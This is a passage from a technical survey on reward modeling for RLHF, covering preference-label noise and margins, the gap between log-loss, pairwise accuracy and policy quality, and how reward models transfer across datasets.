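The argument depends on a well-specified model. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) describes how fast rates fail when a class contains only two predictions and the labels are evenly split, and notes that the example carries over to log-loss. If a model can only predict 70% for one response or 70% for the other, an even split gives both predictions the same loss. A split of 51 to 49 makes one of them slightly better, but it takes many labels to find out which, so the margin matters again in this case.

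Predicting winners can be hard even when the model is well specified. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) proves that efficient learning is impossible in general for linear rewards with Bradley–Terry noise, because the preference probability passes smoothly through ½ where two rewards are equal. Learning is efficient if the noise satisfies the Tsybakov condition and the embeddings are well behaved. The impossibility result does not rule out fast rates for log-loss, since a tiny error in a reward difference can reverse the order of a near-tie while barely changing the log-loss.

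### How many human comparisons are close

Luo and colleagues cite the InstructGPT data as an example of high consensus. But the contractors' 72.6% agreement rate doesn't show that close pairs were rare.

The agreement rate a fixes the average of (2η − 1)² at 2a − 1. Pairs within γ of ½ contribute at most 4γ² each to this average, and all other pairs at most 1. The share of close pairs is therefore at most

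2(1 − a) / (1 − 4γ²).

At 73% agreement, anywhere from 0% to 56% of pairs could split 60 to 40 or closer. The next table gives three possibilities with this agreement rate. In the middle row, reward differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

| How preferences vary across pairs | Pairs at 60–40 or closer | Accuracy ceiling | Four labels split 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on 46%, evenly split on 54% | 54% | 73% | 20% |
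| Bell curve of reward differences | 13% | 80% | 15% |
| 84 to 16 on every pair | 0% | 84% | 11% |

The first row violates both conditions, the second satisfies Tsybakov's with α = ½, and the third satisfies Massart's with γ = 0.34.

Four labels per pair can distinguish these cases, as the last column shows, but three can't, because all three match on 60% of pairs in every row. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several labels per pair, including MultiPref and two HelpSteer sets, and reports that they differ in how much annotators disagree. MultiPref has four labels per pair, but an analyst would have to allow for differences between its experts and crowdworkers.

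Estimating α itself is harder because it depends on pairs whose winning probabilities are very close to ½. Distinguishing a 55–45 pair from an even one takes almost 400 labels on that pair, far more than any preference dataset has. Luo and colleagues nevertheless describe their margin condition as verifiable from estimated winning probabilities.

Grades of preference are cheaper to collect. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 marked a response as significantly, moderately, slightly or negligibly better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes how developers have converted such grades into training targets. One method assigns the four grades winning probabilities of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. If those figures were right, the Massart condition would hold with γ = 0.15, but the developers chose them by hand.

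When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments, their slight preferences were less stable than their strong ones, with a consistency of 58.6%. If the two sessions count as independent answers, that rate would result if every pair split 71 to 29, or if 83% of pairs split evenly and the rest were certain. The strong preferences could also include many evenly split pairs. The scale had an "about the same" option, so some participants may have changed their answer to a tie.

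Studies of disagreement give reasons to expect some pairs to have preference probabilities near ½. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers from people with no preference. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences between annotators reflect a real diversity of values rather than errors. A pair can therefore be close because everyone is undecided or because two groups firmly disagree. Adding the annotator's group to the reward model's input would restore a wide margin only in the second case.

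### Corrupting labels on purpose

In a simulation, Luo and colleagues tested how ambiguous labels affect regret. They made 10% to 80% of the training pairs ambiguous by redrawing each pair's preference probability at random from between 40% and 60%. They then trained a small network on these data and tested it on uncorrupted data. As the share of ambiguous pairs grew, regret rose and varied more from run to run.

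This supports the claim that clear labels help, but it doesn't test the exponent. The redrawn probabilities average 50%, so if the corrupted pairs are a random sample, the procedure is equivalent to replacing a share m of the labels with coin flips. The distance of every η from ½ is then multiplied by 1 − m, which changes C in the Tsybakov condition but not α. The simulation also kept the number of comparisons fixed, so it contains no learning curve.

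Afsharrad and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a reward model based on Llama 3.1 and 8,677 training comparisons from HelpSteer2. They replaced some of the labels, which ranged from −3 ("significantly worse") to +3 ("significantly better"), with grades drawn at random. The last column gives a rough estimate, (1 − m)², of how much clean data would be equally informative. This is because multiplying the strength of a preference by 1 − m multiplies the number of labels needed to detect it by 1/(1 − m)².

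| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy | Equivalent clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 100% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% | 56% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 25% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% | 6% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% | 0% |

Corrupting half the labels lowered the score on RewardBench by 8.6 points, or about 4 points for each halving of the equivalent data. On RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, the drop was only 2.5 points. Each row comes from a single training run, and some of the differences are probably due to chance. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, for example, the model scored 61.9% with half the labels corrupted and 72.4% with three quarters corrupted.

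Shifting labels by one grade had little effect on RewardBench accuracy, which stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when the researchers shifted every label. A one-grade shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, so this kind of noise barely changes which response wins.

Random replacement affects easy and hard pairs equally, whereas people make more mistakes on close pairs. Im and Li tested both kinds of noise. In one set of experiments, they flipped every label with the same probability, which satisfies the Massart condition if the original labels are clean. In the other, they made flips more likely when the true rewards were closer. Their theorem covers both cases, with small adjustments for the second, and accuracy followed similar trends in each. Test accuracy withstood higher noise rates for the behavior whose positive and negative examples were further apart.

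### Removing close pairs

A developer who knew η could make the Massart condition true by deleting every pair whose η is within γ of ½. In practice, developers filter by how strongly annotators say they prefer a response, or by whether annotators agree. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta kept only the two strongest of four preference grades when it trained Llama 3. The benchmark *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus.

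Such filters don't guarantee a margin, because three annotators who choose at random will all agree a quarter of the time. In the first row of the agreement table, 23% of the pairs that pass a filter requiring three matching labels would still be evenly split, meaning that a new annotator would match those labels only half the time.

Filtering also limits a guarantee to the pairs that remain. For the bell curve of reward differences, deleting every pair with a preference split of 70–30 or closer removes 28% of the data and raises the accuracy ceiling from 80% to 88%. A model with a certified accuracy of 85% on the remaining pairs could be about 72% to 78% accurate on all pairs, depending on how it orders the deleted ones. A language model in training will also produce such close pairs, and the reward model will have to score them.

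The evidence on whether filtering improves training is mixed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that training on clear, verified preferences gave substantially better results on every benchmark. It also reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting. The verification process improved the labels in other ways too, so removing close pairs may not be the main cause of the better results.

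Liu and colleagues tested the opposite approach by adding ties. They labeled the pairs with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and kept the training set at 32,768 pairs while varying the share of ties, which they labeled as 50% for each response.

| Share of ties | Llama 1B, same source | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same source | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
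| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Replacing a quarter of the decisive pairs with ties raised accuracy on pairs from the same source by about a point, though the differences are close to the variation between runs. Log-loss measured against the labeling model's probabilities improved much more, falling from 1.04 to 0.33 nats for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. A pair labeled as a tie shows that the two rewards should be equal, even though it contains no information about which response is better.

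A human's forced choice between two equally good responses is much less informative than a 50% label. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the same pairs and changed only the precision of the labels. When the Llama model trained on the labeling model's exact probabilities instead of single random choices, its RewardBench accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.9%. Training on labels with five grades gave 81.0%. Accuracy on pairs from the same source rose by only half a point. The experiment assumes that graded labels are correct on average, which may not be true of human grades. If it is, collecting finer labels on close pairs would, unlike filtering, preserve the original population of pairs.

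## Why log-loss, pairwise accuracy and reward error can move apart

Most of the theorems described so far bound log-loss or squared reward error. Experimenters usually report pairwise accuracy, and developers care how good a language model is after they use the reward to improve it. Converting a bound on one of these measures into a bound on another weakens the guarantee, sometimes so much that it is no longer useful.

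### From log-loss to accuracy

Training minimizes log-loss as a surrogate for the error rate, which doesn't change smoothly with the scores. Theorists call a surrogate calibrated if the error rate approaches its lowest possible value whenever the surrogate approaches its own. This is separate from whether a model's predicted probabilities are calibrated.

To see that log-loss has this property, take one pair on which a share η of annotators, more than half, prefers the first response. The model predicts a share p. Its excess log-loss is the KL divergence between the two predictions, which is at least 2(η − p)² by Pinsker's inequality. If the model orders the pair wrongly, p is at most ½, so the excess log-loss is at least 2(η − ½)², or (2η − 1)²/2. The wrong order raises the expected error by 2η − 1. Therefore

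excess error ≤ √(2 × excess log-loss).

A correctly ordered pair has no excess error, so the inequality holds there too. It also holds on average over many pairs, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the linear theory predicted an excess log-loss of about 0.02 nats. Under the inequality, accuracy can then be as much as √0.04, or 20 points, below the ceiling. A gap this large occurs if every pair splits annotators 60 to 40 and the model leans very slightly toward the less popular response each time. Its excess log-loss is then about 0.02 nats, and its accuracy is 40% against a ceiling of 60%.

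Excess log-loss gives a tighter bound on lost accuracy when preferences are clearer. If every pair splits 84 to 16, each wrongly ordered pair adds at least 0.25 nats of excess log-loss. An average excess of 0.02 nats then allows errors on at most 8% of pairs, which lowers accuracy by at most 5.4 points.

Pairwise accuracy does not bound log-loss, because a model can order every pair as well as possible and still have a very large log-loss. The next table compares three hypothetical models on the same 100 labeled pairs.

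| Model | Pairs ordered correctly | Size of each score difference | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1 point | 0.61 |
| B (A's scores times 10) | 70 | 10 points | 3.00 |
| C | 75 | 0.1 points | 0.67 |

A and B have the same accuracy, but B's log-loss is more than four times that of guessing. A developer who chose by log-loss would pick A, although C is the most accurate. Multiplying C's scores by 11 would lower its log-loss to 0.56 nats without changing its accuracy.

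When Liu, Pan and colleagues added ties to the training data of their Gemma reward model, its log-loss improved far more than its accuracy.

### From log-loss to reward error

Because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, theorems measure the error in score differences. Even these are hard to recover when they are large. If no difference exceeds B in size, rearranging the inequality behind the fast rates for log-loss gives

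mean squared error of the differences ≤ 2(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) × excess log-loss.

The factor grows roughly like exp(B).

| Largest difference B | Factor | Root-mean-square error allowed by 0.02 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 | 0.45 points |
| 3 points | 44 | 0.94 points |
| 5 points | 301 | 2.5 points |
| 10 points | 44,000 | 30 points |

The bound in the last row is vacuous because two numbers between −10 and 10 can't differ by more than 20. The excess log-loss would have to be below about 0.00002 nats to guarantee an error of at most one point at B = 10.

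A reward error on a lopsided pair adds little log-loss because annotators almost always prefer the same response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a 10-point reward lead wins 99.995% of comparisons, and one with a 5-point lead wins 99.3%. A model that predicts a lead of 5 when the true lead is 10 has an excess log-loss of only 0.006 nats. The same five-point error on an evenly matched pair adds 1.8 nats, about 280 times as much.

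### Order consistency

A developer who only wants to find the best response may not need to know the size of the reward differences between responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes order consistency as the goal instead. A reward model is order-consistent if it ranks any two responses the way the true reward does, so the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one. Replacing every score r with 10r or r³ changes the predicted probabilities but not the order, so high accuracy doesn't require calibrated probabilities.

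Recovering the true order of responses doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues assume only that annotators pick the truly better response at least half the time, and more often when the gap in reward is larger. Most annotators therefore prefer the better response, so a model with the highest achievable accuracy ranks responses in their true order, except for pairs on which annotators split evenly. As an alternative to Bradley–Terry training, they propose training an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's raw output as the reward.

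Their theorem for models below the ceiling requires more accuracy than human labels allow. It applies only if a model's accuracy on the noisy labels exceeds 85%, but 73% agreement between annotators implies a ceiling of at most 84%. Even when it applies, the theorem guarantees the true order for more than half of pairs only if label accuracy exceeds 98.4%.

Ranking responses correctly is also not enough when a developer maximizes average reward. Suppose one language model always gives a response worth 0 points. Another gives a response worth 1 point 90% of the time and one worth −10 points the other 10%, for an average of −0.1. A reward model that scores the −10 response at −5 and the other two correctly still ranks all three in the right order, but it gives the second language model an average of 0.4, which places the worse language model above the better one.

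### Nearly perfect accuracy and a bad policy

A reward model can also make very few ordering errors and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose a language model gives a harmful response to a prompt once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model scores this response highest but ranks all others correctly. Its accuracy on random pairs of samples is 99.98%. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, would choose the harmful response 0.1% of the time with N = 10 and 63% of the time with N = 10,000. A policy trained with unrestricted reinforcement learning would eventually produce it every time.

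An accuracy above 99.98% would rule out this mistake, but the accuracy needed depends on how rare the harmful response is. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) treats the general problem, and its subtitle states that low training error does not guarantee low regret. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, attributes the problem to the change in the distribution of responses during optimization, which can favor responses that were rare or absent in the preference data.

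These examples show what can happen. Several experiments have measured how well accuracy predicts the quality of actual policies, and they show that this depends heavily on how developers use the reward.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Among less accurate models, accuracy still predicts best-of-N results fairly well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark where most questions require picking the one correct response out of four. Each model was then used to choose among 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding and other areas. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on this second task.

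In *RMB*, scores on the paper's own benchmark correlated positively with the results of choosing among five responses, while scores on the older RewardBench correlated poorly. A test with several losing responses per prompt generally predicted these results better than a pairwise test.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. For each pair, they measured the true reward gained by optimizing the copy as a fraction of the gain from optimizing the true reward directly. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling.

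They also derived the relationship that would hold if a learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Let d be the average gain in true reward for each point gained in learned reward. Wen and colleagues solved their equations numerically, but the result has a simple form:

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d) / π.

Accuracy here means agreement with the true order, without annotator noise. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to d = 0.35, 80% to 0.65 and 90% to 0.90. Some of the reward models tested fell well off this curve, and models with similar accuracy differed in whether heavy optimization lowered the true reward. Errors in a real reward model are therefore not just independent noise.

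### Reinforcement learning and reward variance

Accuracy is a weaker guide to reinforcement learning, which uses the size of score differences as well as their order. When Wen and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, to optimize policies against the same ten reward models, the rank correlation dropped from 0.75 to 0.61.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation based on reward variance, which is how widely a reward model's scores vary across the responses a policy is likely to give. Low variance weakens the training signal. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times as long. A perfectly accurate reward model can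 have arbitrarily low variance, and in some cases a policy learns more slowly from it than from a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

The test used an existing reward model as the true reward, and five others were trained on its labels. These five differed in the share of training prompts whose response pairs came from the policy itself, with the remaining pairs coming from UltraFeedback. Squeezing the true scores together without changing their order produced another model that was perfectly accurate but had low variance. All scores were on the same overall scale.

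| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. With longer training, gains from learned rewards leveled off sooner and could reverse.

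After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative figure partly reflects the decision to include the squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. The five trained models rank in the same order by variance and by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so comparing them can't show which of the two explains the gain. The evidence that variance matters independently of accuracy comes from the two perfectly accurate models.

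Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors can even speed up learning. In their simplest case, with one prompt and unrelated responses, training raises a response's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) at a rate equal to

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

A mediocre response with probability 20% and reward 0.3 above average gains probability at a rate of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, while an excellent response with probability 1% and reward 0.9 above average gains it at 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The policy may therefore settle on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response low prevents this, but the error lowers its measured accuracy whenever the test pairs that response with a worse one.

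Shang and colleagues modified accuracy to give more weight to harmful errors. The new measures usually correlated better with performance after RLHF for Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Similar benchmark scores, different policies

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models for PPO. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, which averaged around 60 on nine tasks, compared with 54.1 for the starting language model. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used for PPO, or when it started from a different version of the language model than the policy did. For example, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for a Tulu 3 policy, although both derive from the same Llama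 3.1 base model. For this reason, some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped.

In *R-Align* (2026), two generative reward models had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. A policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed, though the reward rose steadily in both runs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, whereas response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

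*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that poorly calibrated probabilities could be part of the problem, because benchmark accuracy doesn't reveal them. Wen and colleagues found little support for this. Expected calibration error, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, had a rank correlation of 0.17 with their best-of-N results and 0.06 with their PPO results, while accuracy on the same responses had correlations of 0.66 and 0.67. However, calibration error is a poor substitute for reward variance, since a model can be calibrated overall and still barely distinguish between one policy's responses.

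### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, with separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. To vary accuracy, they used reward models from different stages of training. The accuracy of the relevance reward models ranged from 49% to 69%.

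This is weak evidence that higher accuracy does harm. Chen and colleagues evaluated the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracy was 70% for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness. These models were barely more accurate than the best reward models in the experiment, so their errors could have changed which policy ranked best. The amount of training also affects the spacing of the scores as well as their accuracy. For relevance and completeness, the reward model used to train the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, as the variance theory would predict, but for factuality it gave less variable rewards.

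### Accuracy and human votes

The most favorable result for accuracy comes from LMArena's benchmark of human votes and verifiable answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models, without knowing which was which.

Among the measures based on human preferences, pairwise accuracy predicted these votes best. The benchmark's highest overall correlation with the votes was 0.77, which rose to 0.80 when each reward model's weakest categories were given the most weight. A reward model's accuracy in ranking 20 existing language models barely predicted the votes, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them.

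With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures against the same nine outcomes, which tends to inflate the highest correlation. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original Llama model, though by less than the margin of error.

### Why the studies disagree

Frick and colleagues trained policies with DPO, using each reward model only to select responses. For each prompt, the highest-scoring of 16 samples became the winner and one of random rank became the loser. Training did not use the size of the scores, so low reward variance could not harm it. All samples also came from the original model, which limited the opportunity to exploit rare errors. In both respects, the method resembles best-of-N more than PPO. The accuracy test also used votes from the same website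 that was later used to judge the policies.

A high correlation is also easier to obtain when the reward models vary more in quality. Frick and colleagues chose mostly strong performers on RewardBench, whose small differences in score may reflect tuning to the benchmark. The 113 models in *RewardBench 2* varied much more. The ten models in the label-flipping experiment started from the same base model and differed mainly in the amount of random noise in their labels, whereas public reward models also differ in their biases, the spacing of their scores and the kinds of response they can judge.

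Wen and colleagues found that taking test responses from the policy itself didn't consistently improve predictions. But in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the trained model that was most accurate on UltraFeedback, out of five, was the least accurate on the policy's own responses. These findings may differ because of how the reward models were varied. Random label flips probably lower accuracy on all responses, whereas changing the source of the training pairs improves accuracy on one kind of response and reduces it on another.

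No single ranking of reward models can suit every policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between language models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own setup instead of using the published model directly.

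## Accuracy across datasets compared with domain-adaptation bounds

A reward model's held-out accuracy applies only to comparisons from the same source as its training data, but developers often use the model on other prompts, on responses from other language models, or for people whose preferences differ from the annotators'. Domain-adaptation bounds give an upper limit on the model's error on such a target source, based on its error on the training source and measures of how much the two sources differ.

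### Training on one dataset and testing on six

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on three datasets and tested each model on six. The table gives accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter base model, averaged over three runs. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and Nectar, and people labeled the other datasets.

| Training data | Anthropic dialogues | Chatbot Arena | UltraFeedback | Nectar | WebGPT answers | Summaries |
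|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 70.4% | 67.4% | 63.9% | 68.9% | 59.5% | 55.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.2% | 74.1% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 58.0% | 74.4% | 77.7% | 69.7% | 62.2% | 62.5% |

Each model was between 1.5 and 20 points less accurate on the other datasets than on its own. The best model for a dataset is usually one trained on it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports the same pattern for Anthropic's dialogues, UltraFeedback and a dataset from Skywork. Chatbot Arena is an exception here, because the UltraFeedback model predicted Arena votes as well as the model trained on them, perhaps because the Arena dataset has only 22,000 comparisons.

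Before their large sweep on StackExchange, Wang and colleagues compared three forums as training sources for *WorldPM*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum, and another model on StackExchange's mathematics board alone.

| Test comparisons | StackExchange | Mathematics board only | Quora | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.8% | 62.9% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
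| Right or wrong answers | 62.1% | 62.0% | 57.7% | 59.4% |
| RMB | 76.7% | 75.0% | 66.1% | 59.5% |
| RewardBench | 84.4% | 83.3% | 69.0% | 77.0% |
| RM-Bench | 72.5% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 60.7% |

Neither Quora nor Reddit was consistently the better training source. The model trained on Reddit scored 8 points higher than the Quora model on RewardBench but 5 points lower on Arena votes. The mathematics board's result is more surprising, because its posts look nothing like most chatbot conversations. The model trained on them still came within 2 points of the general StackExchange model on four benchmarks and beat it on RM-Bench, which includes mathematics. Good transfer evidently did not require similar subject matter.

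### Prompts, responses and annotators

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes switching datasets as a compound shift in prompts, responses and labeling policy. Preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic's helpfulness data, 275 in UltraFeedback and 389 in HelpSteer3, but annotators prefer the longer response at similar rates in all three, between 56% and 59% of the time.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, separated some of these changes. They used a reward model as the annotator, which kept the preferences constant, and built four kinds of test set:

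- training prompts with new responses from the same language models
- new prompts with responses from the same language models
- training prompts with responses from new language models
- new prompts with responses from new language models

One paper attributes poor generalization to training that makes the network's internal states vary too much in size, which produces extreme rewards. A penalty that pushes the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero gave better accuracy than the baseline methods in all four cases tested.

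*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) varies the prompt while keeping the responses fixed. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four prompts that each made a different response the right choice. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal response, while a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a casual one. A reward model that ignored the prompt, such as one that always preferred longer responses, would therefore score 50% on pairs and pick the right response out of four 25% of the time.

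The best results among 24 reward models were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on picking one response out of four. The models' scores clearly depend on the prompt, but their other biases often outweigh it. The benchmark doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from a change in data source, because the 24 models had different training data. Language models also did most of the quality control, and people inspected only a fifth of the tasks, so the highest accuracy human judges could reach is unknown.

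### Features that predict labels in only one source

A reward model can do well on held-out comparisons by using features that predict the label only in the source it was trained on. Early in their StackExchange training, Wang and colleagues' models were already 82% accurate on held-out pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% accurate when voters preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose slowly, increasing logarithmically with the amount of data.

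With those early figures, a model's accuracy depends heavily on how often the longer response wins. If it wins 60% of the time in the training source and 40% in the target, accuracy falls from 72% to 67%, even if the model's accuracy within each group is the same in both sources. A developer can't detect this change from unlabeled pairs.

The identity of the model that wrote a response can be another such feature. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two human preference datasets. Every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from 5, so they could compare the probability of predicting that pair correctly with and without it in training.

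One of the datasets, PRISM, has responses from 21 language models. Apart from the strength of the user's preference, the identity of the responding model was the feature most clearly related to memorization. The reward models had learned which language models people usually like. They did much worse on unseen pairs where the user preferred a response from a less popular model, and training on such a pair removed much of the error. In the other dataset, Community, all responses to a prompt come from the same language model, so the reward models couldn't use this shortcut. They did worse on unseen comparisons from one education group, almost all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues caution that these are associations and that five held-out runs per pair give noisy estimates.

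Other datasets show how much accuracy this shortcut can provide. The *IsoVRBench* study by Li and colleagues also covers a benchmark of videos from 12 generators. On that benchmark, a rule that used only the two generators' identities predicted 77.4% of human labels, compared with 73.2% for the reward model that did best on the study's own tests. *Style over Substance* (2026) reports a similar result for written descriptions of emotions. A rule based on how often each system wins agreed with 66% of the labels, and a simple classifier using word frequencies identified the system that wrote a text with 99.5% accuracy.

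A rule like this can't distinguish between two responses from the same system, so a reward model that relied on it completely would drop from 77% to 50% accuracy on such pairs.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

How a model computes its reward also affects transfer. Most of the reward models described so far are explicit, with a linear layer that outputs the score. DPO instead gives the implicit reward

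r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the trained language model, π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant.

Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same datasets, using three base models. The explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of runs on held-out comparisons from the training source, but in 95% of runs on other datasets. On those other datasets, the implicit model was less accurate by 3 points on average and by up to 7. It was also less accurate than the explicit model when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses changed. *RMGAP* includes two Tulu 3 models with the same base. The explicit one scored 62.7% on pairs, and the implicit one, trained with DPO, scored 55.4%.

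Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to generate them. Their test problem was to find a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to do even though a proposed route is easy to check. The implicit model couldn't generate a single valid route, but it recognized them with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%. This is evidence against an earlier explanation that implicit reward models do worse because they have the harder task of learning to generate good responses as well as recognize them.

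Their own explanation is that implicit models depend more on the exact words of a response. To see why, consider one training step on a comparison in which y⁺ beat y⁻, with the network's internal states held fixed. In an explicit model, the reward of another response changes in proportion to

⟨h, h⁺ − h⁻⟩,

where h is that response's internal state and h⁺ and h⁻ are the states for the winner and loser. A paraphrase of the winner usually has a similar internal state, so its reward rises too. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. If a paraphrase uses different tokens, its reward can fall when the winner's reward rises. Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token responses and fixed internal states, an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens that it didn't see in training, while an explicit model can rank them correctly.

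They confirmed the effect by training models to prefer statements of agreement over statements of disagreement. Explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit models were 100% accurate and the implicit models about 2%. The next table shows results from a more realistic test with six base models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Test comparisons | Explicit | Implicit |
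|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row contradicts the claim that implicit rewards generally transfer poorly. On reasoning questions, Lin and colleagues' explicit model did better than the implicit one after training on UltraFeedback (83.0% to 71.7%) but worse after training on Chatbot Arena (62.0% to 73.6%). The explanation based on wording accounts for the paraphrase results, but not for which kind of model does better on a new subject.

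### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The standard domain-adaptation bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Let S be the training source, T the target, and R_S(h) and R_T(h) the pairwise error of a reward model h on each. Every model in a class H satisfies

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

- R_S(h) is the source error. A developer can estimate it with held-out comparisons or limit it with any of the earlier bounds.
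- d(S, T) is the divergence between the domains. For any two models in H, take the share of pairs on which they choose different winners, and compare this share between S and T. Half the divergence is the largest difference that any two models in H produce.
- λ is the joint error, the lowest value of R_S(h) + R_T(h) that any single model in H can reach.

The proof compares h with the model h* that attains the joint error. On the target, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds that on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). On the source, h and h* can disagree only if one of them is wrong, which happens with probability at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound.

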